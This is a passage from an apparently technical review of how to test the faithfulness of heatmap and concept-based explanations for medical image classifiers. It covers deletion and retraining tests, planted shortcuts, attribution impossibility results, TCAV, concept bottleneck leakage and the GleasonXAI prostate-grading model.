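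Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the regions, again from the highest score down. With the first map, the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The area under this curve is 0.70, and for insertion a larger area is better.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion gives better scores to sharp maps, because the probability falls fastest when a map picks out a small decisive region. Insertion gives better scores to more spread-out maps, because secondary evidence helps the classifier recognise an image that is still mostly empty. The paper prefers deletion because it at least begins close to the real image.

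### The problem with blanked regions

A classifier usually hasn't been trained on X-rays with black squares in them. If its predicted probability drops when a square is blacked out, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar input. A black square over a lung can even look like evidence itself, because it resembles the air around a collapsed lung.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of everyday photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered this way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the input was unfamiliar.

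### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each heatmap method, they replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test image with filler. They then trained five networks from scratch at each level and measured their accuracy. Because the networks were trained on images containing the filler, a large drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information.

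They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

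On three large sets of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

A serious limitation of ROAR for medical use is that it tests new networks instead of the one that needs explaining. For the classifier that relies on a scanner mark in the corner of a mammogram, a faithful map highlights the mark, and ROAR removes it from every image. The new networks can learn to recognise tumours instead, so their accuracy may hardly fall and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. ROAR is better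 suited to finding out which pixels contain information about the disease than which of them a particular classifier used.

### More natural filling

Retraining also lets the network learn from where pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights leaves a hole where the object was. A retrained network can get the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map is wrongly scored as bad.

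To see how much a hole's shape can reveal, they trained networks on the masks alone, which record where pixels were removed but not their values. On a set of small photographs, these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes hard to detect. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

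missing pixel = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

When a missing pixel's neighbours are also missing, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the formula.

The new filler made the results more consistent. A good heatmap method should do well whether the test removes the most important or the least important pixels first. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between these two tests was −0.01 with a fixed filler and retraining, and 0.61 with the new filler. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. ROAD therefore leaves retraining out, which cuts the time to test one method from more than an hour to 33 seconds.

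Filling a hole from neighbouring pixels suits medical images only when the hole is small. A hole the size of a small nodule may become plausible lung tissue, but one the size of a lung lobe becomes a smooth grey gradient without vessels or ribs, unlike any real patient's scan.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a weakness in both tests by blurring finished heatmaps before scoring them. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it cannot make a map more faithful. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81, though many of the differences were small.

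The reason seems to be that blurry maps remove pixels in solid blocks. This was tested on bird photographs with random masks, which contained no information about the classifier. Networks retrained after half the pixels were removed individually were still right 71% of the time. When a single rectangle covering half the image was removed instead, accuracy was 28%.

This bias matters for comparisons between smooth maps, such as Grad-CAM's, and speckled gradient maps. A random ranking of single pixels is too easy to beat, so random blobs as large as those in the map would be a fairer control.

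### Masking attention in a breast MRI classifier

Vision transformers allow a cleaner kind of removal because the removed squares need no filler. Attention masking leaves these squares out whenever the network updates its lists of numbers, and rescales the other attention weights to add up to 1. If three squares have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the test removes the first, the others get 0.6 and 0.4. Similarly, an aggregator for whole slides can run on fewer tiles.

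Poolpol and colleagues compared this with three ways of filling squares, using their breast MRI classifier. They divided a public dataset of 1,022 single-breast scans by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. On the test scans, they removed squares in steps of 5% and recorded the classifier's confidence. The three fillers were black, white and the darkest value in each scan. The black and white fillers were outside the range of brightness in the test scans.

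They tested seven methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout give the same map for every diagnosis. The other five give a map specific to each diagnosis: Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, gradient attention rollout, GMAR, and Grad-SAM, which weights attention maps by the gradient. The table gives the deletion scores of these five, averaged over the three diagnoses, with lower scores being better.

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
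|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black squares, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. A classifier that always divided its confidence equally among the three diagnoses would score 0.333, and with black squares even a random order scored close to that. It seems that a few black squares anywhere in the scan were enough to disrupt the prediction, so the test measured the effect of the filler more than the quality of the maps.

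Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the top two methods with every filler, but their order varied. They tied on deletion with attention masking. Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion (0.637 against 0.621, where higher is better), while gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead when only the first 30% of deletion steps counted (0.110 against 0.117, where lower is better). The margins of error overlap in all these comparisons, so the study doesn't establish which of the two is better. Barekatain and Glocker had earlier found that both methods performed well on two-dimensional images.

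Comparing these maps with plain attention maps by deletion may be unfair to the attention maps. Deletion measures confidence in one diagnosis, so it favours maps that single out evidence for that diagnosis, whereas an attention map also includes evidence against it. To separate this advantage from the rest of the method, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the gradient-based maps by averaging each method's maps over the three diagnoses. They used absolute gradients so that positive and negative effects did not cancel.

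| Method | Deletion, one diagnosis | Deletion, averaged | Insertion, one diagnosis | Insertion, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |
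| Random | – | 0.512 | – | 0.505 |

Averaging removed the lead of the two best methods. Grad-CAM fell behind both attention maps, and gradient attention rollout scored about the same as they did on deletion and worse on insertion. Much of these methods' apparent advantage over attention therefore comes from targeting a specific diagnosis. This helps a doctor who asks why the answer was "malignant", but it doesn't show that gradients trace the classifier's computation better than attention does. Averaging may also damage some methods more than others, and Poolpol and colleagues do not claim that it is the best way to build a class-agnostic map.

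The comparison is still valid despite the classifier's modest accuracy (57%, with 53% of malignant cases detected), because a faithful map should show what a classifier used however accurate it is. The modest accuracy does limit how far the ranking generalises. A more accurate classifier might depend on a small lesion where this one depended on diffuse features, and the methods may differ in how well they show each kind of evidence.

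### Outlines and faithfulness on tumour tiles

The harder tests of faithfulness would be unnecessary if maps that match an expert's outline were also the most faithful. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) measured both properties on PatchCamelyon, a public set of 220,026 tiles from lymph node slides. Each tile is 96 pixels wide and is labelled by whether its central 32-pixel square contains any tumour.

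The study used three convolutional networks with AUROCs from 0.968 to 0.987. It compared Grad-CAM, Deep SHAP, two versions of LIME, and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position in a feature map separately. One version of LIME averaged the maps from three ways of dividing a tile into superpixels. The other used square grids of seven sizes.

For agreement with pathologists, da Silva calculated the IoU on 2,847 tiles with outlined tumours, leaving out tiles that a network had misclassified. For faithfulness, the study used deletion, insertion and the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in probability over *K* steps of removal:

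AOPC = (1/*K*) × Σₖ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with the top *k* pixels removed)]

Removed pixels took the tile's average value. The table gives averages over the three networks.

| Method | IoU with outlines | AOPC (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| LIME, averaged | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 31.7 |
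| SHAP | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM++ matched the pathologists' outlines best, with an IoU of 0.52 on the most accurate network, but SHAP had the best faithfulness scores. *A denoising autoencoder–enhanced ResNet 50 framework for explainable brain tumor classification* reports a similar result for brain tumour MRI. Grad-CAM concentrated best on the tumour, but removing the regions that LIME highlighted lowered the prediction slightly more.

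The split on PatchCamelyon is small, however. Apart from SHAP, the methods rank in the same order on both kinds of measure. SHAP's AOPC is 0.04 higher than Grad-CAM++'s, and da Silva reports no significance test for this difference. The IoU difference between the two methods on the most accurate network is not significant, with a reported p-value of 0.12. Yet the reported 95% intervals for the two averages, 0.515–0.525 and 0.453–0.467, are far apart, which is hard to reconcile with that p-value.

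SHAP's first place on three faithfulness measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. AOPC is the starting probability minus the average probability during deletion, so it measures nearly the same thing as the deletion score. All three measures fill or blur pixels without retraining the classifier, and the study includes no random pixel order for comparison. Given the MRI results, it is hard to know how close to 0.61 a random map would have scored.

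da Silva also reports a correlation of 0.81 between a network's AUROC and its maps' agreement with the outlines, and takes this as indirect evidence that the networks learned real signs of disease. The 15 average IoUs in the paper give a rank correlation of only about 0.50, and they come from just three networks. A direct test would change the tumour or a suspected shortcut and measure the effect on the prediction.

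### Planted shortcuts

Removal tests have no known right answer, because nobody knows in advance what the classifier used. Researchers can create a known answer by adding a mark to the training images of one class. If a network learns to depend on the mark, a faithful map should highlight it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children before puberty. They then added the mark to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as a shortcut model if more than 85% of these images moved to the marked class, and as clean if fewer than 10% moved whichever mark was added.

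The researchers compared maps using structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical). Their ideal map highlighted only the tag. These are the average results for hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model's map with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
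| Shortcut and clean models' maps of images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row suggests that all four methods can reveal a visible tag, but the clean model's maps also resembled the ideal map, even though that model ignored the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on it. Guided backpropagation had the highest score in both rows, which fits the earlier finding that its maps resemble the output of an edge detector. The methods did not reliably reveal the blurred background.

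The bottom row represents the case where a developer does not suspect a tag and inspects images without one, so no map can highlight the tag. The two models' maps differed for most methods, but ordinary retraining can change maps this much, so the difference would not alert anyone.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For the shortcut model, the median rating without an explanation was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses. Radiologists might do better with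 X-rays, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that people will notice an unexpected shortcut by browsing heatmaps.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested a wider range of methods on classifiers that detected an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They used three marks: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanting block across the lower part of the image. They added one of these marks to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images, and used the same proportion in the test images. AUROC rose with that proportion, reaching almost 1 when every positive image had the mark.

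The evaluation included only test images for which adding or removing a mark changed the prediction, so the classifier must have used the mark. The main measure was the share of the mark's pixels that were among the highest-scoring 10% in the heatmap. Another measure was how much the heatmap changed when the mark appeared, since a changed prediction should come with a changed heatmap.

The five post hoc methods were SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and a method that generates counterfactual images. SHAP did best. It detected the tag extremely well but struggled with the vertical lines, probably because the small tag fitted inside one of the regions that SHAP hides and the long lines did not. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly. Guided backpropagation gave the mark similar scores whether or not the classifier depended on it.

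Attri-Net, a classifier with a built-in explanation, had the most balanced results. It generates a map for each disease, then makes its prediction from the map with a simple linear formula. It was also the only method that showed the vertical lines in a form people could easily interpret. These results are evidence for building explanations into the classifier, though they come from a single such design.

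The more encouraging results of Sun and colleagues are compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues. Sun's team knew where the mark was and measured the scores there, on images that contained it. They did not test whether a person who had never heard of the mark would find it.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used heatmaps to help examine classifiers of chest X-rays. Clinical Lab Products reports that the classifiers relied on text markers and patient position, which differed between the datasets, instead of on signs of the disease. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* (2021) describes the work as an audit prompted by the question of whether such models were using arrows and other irrelevant features.

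The auditors therefore already had a suspicion, and text markers are as visible and compact as a planted tag. They also edited X-rays by hand and compared the effects with those of random changes, rather than relying on the maps alone. Their success supports using heatmaps to find possible shortcuts, which editing the images can then confirm or rule out. It does not justify trusting a classifier just because its heatmaps look normal.

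### What an impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. This limit is more general than the failures so far, which might be faults of particular methods. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

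The limit applies to questions about small changes, such as whether the output would rise if a pixel became slightly brighter. Three functions of a single pixel show the problem. The baseline is 0 and the pixel's actual value is 1.

- **Rising:** *f*(*x*) = *x*.
- **Flat:** *f*(*x*) = 2*x* up to *x* = 0.5, and 1 after that.
- **Falling:** *f*(*x*) = 3*x* up to *x* = 2/3, where it reaches 2, and 4 − 3*x* after that.

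All three functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so by completeness the pixel's score is 1 in each case. Yet making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the output of the rising function, leave that of the flat one unchanged and lower that of the falling one, so we cannot tell from a positive score which of these would happen. A score of 0 also does not mean that the output is independent of the pixel.

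The theorem extends this to images with many features, under two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user asks about. For example, a black image meets this condition if the user asks about slight changes in brightness. Second, the set of possible models must include functions made of a few straight pieces, like those above. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

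Suppose a user reads a feature's score and then decides between two possible behaviours, such as "the output changes" and "the output does not change". Let the sensitivity be the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour and the specificity the chance of correctly recognising the second, each for the model on which the user does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based only on the score can guarantee better than guessing.

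The theorem concerns guarantees, so it is about the worst case over all models in the set. A particular trained network may behave more simply, and in a linear model the scores give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases, and proved that for a family of simple curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

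Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained small images of digits, clothing or everyday objects. On the images, integrated gradients and SHAP were about as accurate as guessing at predicting how the output would respond when one pixel changed by up to 10% of its range. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did no better on the images but sometimes did much better than guessing on tables of measurements. The image experiments have little bearing on clinical questions, since doctors rarely need to know the effect of one pixel, but Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the theorem to groups of features.

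The gradient still reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change, because that is what it measures. Integrated gradients still divides up the difference between an image and its baseline. The theorem does not cover replacing a region with the baseline, because it requires the baseline to lie outside the range of changes in question. This helps explain how SHAP, which hides regions or compares them with reference values, could do well in the tests by da Silva and by Sun and colleagues.

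*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that if a function's output depends on a group of correlated features, separate scores for the individual features cannot describe it correctly, even when the function is very simple. It also shows that scoring features in groups can avoid this problem.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature within some range can move the output by more than *ε*. Testing *n* random values in that range gives no false alarms, and the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

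1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

Here *δ* is the size of the range and *L* is the steepest slope the model can have. If 2*ε*/(*Lδ*) is 0.1, then 22 runs are enough to detect the effect at least 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, covering all combinations of small changes to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs.

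A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on a scanner mark can erase the mark from 100 images and run the classifier on them again. The change in the predictions directly measures how much they depend on the mark.

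## Explaining predictions with concepts chosen in advance

A heatmap doesn't show which feature in a region mattered, so some concept-based methods start from a list of named features. Some of these methods test a trained classifier for a concept, while others build a classifier that must predict the concepts first.

### Testing a trained classifier for a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors. The user defines a concept by collecting images that show it. The classifier needs no retraining, and the concept need not be among its labels. The method has five steps:

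1. Collect images that show the concept, such as laser scars on the retina, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations (the units' outputs) at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector, *v*.
4. For each image of the class being explained, compute how fast the class logit *y* would rise if the activations moved in that direction: *S* = ∇*y* · *v*.
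5. Report the share of these images for which *S* is positive.

Suppose a layer has two units and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one image is (2, −1), then *S* = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so adding more of the concept would raise the logit. If the gradient for another image is (−1, 0.5), then *S* = −0.2. If *S* is positive for 80 of the class's 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.8.

The score uses only the sign of *S* for each image, so a concept that raises the logit very slightly in every image scores 1, while one that raises it a lot in half of them and lowers it in the rest scores 0.5. Since *S* is a gradient, saturation can also hide a concept that the classifier depends on.

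Even a random set of images yields a direction. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In a network that classifies everyday photographs, this test removed misleading results in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras.

A concept can pass this test and still matter little. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5. Repeating the test also changes only the random images, so if every example of a laser scar came from the same camera, all 500 directions would mix the scar with the camera. Sorting other images by how closely they match the direction can help check for this. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the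 top three were pinstripes, so the direction reflected business clothing. For two similar concepts, they suggest fitting the direction between the two sets of examples instead of against random images.

They also tested TCAV on a task where they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were wrong to varying degrees, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely followed these results. When 50 people judged from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. TCAV had an advantage in this test because the researchers already knew which two concepts to compare.

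The medical experiment used a classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2, which may explain why the classifier often graded level 1 as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted wanted the model to give that sign less weight at level 1. But TCAV only measures the model's dependence on a concept, and the experiment did not test whether such a change would help.

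### Predicting the concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that makes such changes possible. A first stage, *g*, predicts the concepts from the image, and a second stage, *f*, computes the diagnosis from the predicted concepts alone:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

They compared three ways of training the two stages:

- **Independent:** *g* learns to predict the concepts from images, and *f* learns to predict the diagnosis from the true concept labels.
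- **Sequential:** *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising the diagnosis error plus *λ* times the concept error.

A small *λ* lets the network distort the concepts if this improves the diagnosis. With *λ* = 0, the model is an ordinary classifier.

Their medical test used 36,369 knee X-rays, a severity grade for arthritis from 0 to 3, and ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The typical error in the grade (root mean square error) was 0.435 for the independent model, 0.418 for the sequential and joint models, and 0.441 for an ordinary network. The sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. The task favoured concept-based models because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade.

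Koh and colleagues also tried to read the concepts from the ordinary network with a linear model. Its average concept error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. This is a reason for caution with TCAV, which can test a concept well only if the network already represents it along some direction.

The main attraction of a bottleneck is that a clinician can correct it. Suppose the second stage is

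grade = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs

and the first stage reads narrowing as 1 and bone spurs as 3. The predicted grade is 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1. A radiologist sees that most of the supposed spur is an artefact and changes the 3 to a 1, which lowers the grade to 1.1. The correction changes a number in the model, so it doesn't show what removing a real spur would do for the patient.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten were corrected, because its second stage had learned from true values. In a joint model with *λ* = 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error because its concepts no longer matched their intended meaning. No radiologist worked with the models, so the experiment does not show how well people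 would choose and make the corrections.

A bottleneck can also make a model rely less on shortcuts. In a test on bird photographs, the researchers gave each species its own type of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48–50%. Several species share each concept, so concepts correlate less with any one background than species do. A bottleneck would not help if a concept itself correlated with a shortcut, as a collapsed lung does with a chest drain.

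### Concepts that carry hidden information

A model usually gives each concept a number instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose X-rays without bone spurs get a spur value of 0.02 if they come from one hospital and 0.08 if they come from another. Both values mean "no spur", but the second stage can use the difference to identify the hospital. This is called leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the extra information that the exact values *ĉ* give about the diagnosis *y* when the yes-or-no values *c* are already known:

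leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

*H* is the remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that a concept's value can also leak information about other concepts.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found strong evidence of leakage in the knee X-ray task. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a model that received the concept's true value. The table gives the error in the predicted grade.

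| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With a single concept, the joint model was almost as accurate as with all ten, and far more accurate than the concept's true value alone would allow. The number it predicted for that concept must have also carried other information about the grade. A radiologist who read the number as "bone spurs" would misunderstand the prediction, and correcting the number would erase the hidden information.

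Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training the concept stage separately isn't enough. They trained a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data with no 4s or 5s. The true concept values were therefore useless, and accuracy should have been 50%. A second stage trained on the predicted probabilities reached 69%, because how much a digit resembles a 4 is a clue to which digit it is. Independent training prevents this because the second stage is trained only on the true concept labels. On the knee X-rays, independent training reduced accuracy only slightly.

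Other remedies have worked less well. Rounding the values to yes or no removes small differences, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a surprising amount about the images. Forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated also failed. In another test with digits, the group could still predict each of three concepts from any part of the concept layer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a model that must also predict each concept's internal representation from the concept alone, which leaves less room in the representation for other information.

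*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes testing for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that relies on the concepts' meaning should do no better than guessing. On everyday images, the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a model that took its concepts from text descriptions leaked strongly.

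### Concepts read from the wrong place

A model can predict a concept correctly from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made heatmaps for individual concepts in the bird photographs. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, blamed the training labels. The bird dataset gives every member of a species the same concepts, even when a photograph doesn't show the relevant body part, such as the leg. A model also can't tell apart concepts that always occur together. The researchers made pictures of three playing cards with accurate labels and varied combinations. For most concepts, 70–80% of the positive heatmap scores fell on the correct card. When they allowed only a few fixed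 combinations of cards, most maps no longer matched the correct card.

They repeated the comparison on CheXpert chest X-rays, with 13 findings as concepts. When the same findings always appeared together in training, the maps for different concepts highlighted similar areas. When training used each patient's own labels, the maps differed between concepts, but at best an average of just under 40% of the positive scores fell inside radiologists' outlines. Software had extracted the labels from reports, so some were wrong. The maps are also weak evidence of location because they came from guided Grad-CAM, whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network.

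Changing the image is a more direct test. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, measured how much a concept's value changed in three situations:

- Software searched for the most disruptive change outside the concept's own region.
- A different image with the same true value for the concept replaced the original.
- A mask covered the region of an unrelated concept.

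The value should stay about the same in all three. Raman and colleagues found that many commonly used models fail these tests, even on data without shortcuts.

Training a model on where concepts appear can help. In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model both whether a concept was present and where it was. On photographs of faces, they compared how well the facial concepts reconstructed the network's features for the face and for the background. The background error was 1.40 to 1.47 times the face error, so the concepts mostly described the face. The ratio was about 1 for a method trained only on whether concepts were present. A medical version would need an outline for every concept, which would make labelling even more expensive.

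### When the list is incomplete

If the list omits a feature that matters, the model must either lose accuracy or leak information about that feature through the listed concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues built an example with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. Knowing only two of the concepts limits the AUROC to 0.875. A joint model with only those two reached 0.999 because it encoded information about the third in the values of the other two.

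Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not solve this, because across training runs the unit did not reliably capture the third concept and sometimes contained information about the other two. Koh and colleagues suggest a direct path from the image to the diagnosis that bypasses the concepts. This protects accuracy but makes corrections unreliable, because the direct path may still respond to a bone spur after a radiologist sets "bone spur" to zero.

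### GleasonXAI and the cost of labels

Creating a good set of concept labels can take a lot of work, as it did for GleasonXAI, a model for prostate cancer. Pathologists grade this cancer by the structure of its glands, from pattern 3, where they still resemble normal glands, to pattern 5, where they resemble them least. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues recruited 54 pathologists from ten countries for *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2025). A panel of three outlined features such as "poorly formed glands" in each of 1,015 small tissue cores and linked them to a pattern.

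The model predicts a probability for each feature at every pixel, then adds the probabilities of the features that belong to each pattern. If a pixel gets 0.4 for poorly formed glands and 0.3 for cribriform (sieve-like) glands, both signs of pattern 4, the probability of pattern 4 is 0.7. Because this second stage is a fixed sum, it cannot learn to exploit leakage.

The pathologists often disagreed about the features. At least two of the three chose the same pattern for 97.5% of tissue pixels, but the same feature for only 86.4% and the same sub-feature for 67.8%. Mittmann and colleagues therefore trained on the proportion of pathologists who chose each label, which kept minority opinions that a majority vote would have discarded. If two pathologists marked a pixel as solid tumour and the third as comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a tumour), the target was 0.67 for solid tumour and 0.33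 for comedonecrosis.

The study measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and annotated areas divided by the sum of the two areas. For Gleason patterns, GleasonXAI scored 0.713 and a model trained directly on the patterns scored 0.691. Using concepts therefore did not reduce accuracy, but so small a lead on about 150 test cores is weak evidence that it improved accuracy. The score measures overlap within a core, not how often a patient receives the right grade.

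Training on disagreement made a much larger difference in one comparison, between two models that learned the features with the same standard loss function. Mittmann and colleagues scored both on the Gleason patterns, weighting each class equally. The model trained on all three opinions scored 0.625, and the one trained on majority votes scored 0.168.

The model's explanations are less reliable than the Gleason patterns it predicts. Excluding the rarest features, their accuracy ranged from 44% for poorly formed glands to 74% for individual glands. The model never confidently predicted comedonecrosis, although pathologists use it to assess a patient's risk. It was rare in the training data, and the annotators seldom agreed on it. The annotators also saw the assigned Gleason pattern before choosing features to explain it. They could disagree with the pattern, but their labels may partly justify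 a known grade instead of showing how they would have reached it.

### Concepts from image-text models

Image-text models can supply concept scores without hand labels. They learn from images with captions and place both in the same embedding space, so an image lies close to a description that fits it. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* uses one such model, CONCH, to classify whole slides. The chatbot GPT-4o listed features that help to recognise tumour tissue, and a pathologist refined the list. CONCH then embedded a sentence for each feature, such as "an H & E image of necrotic areas" (H & E is the usual tissue stain).

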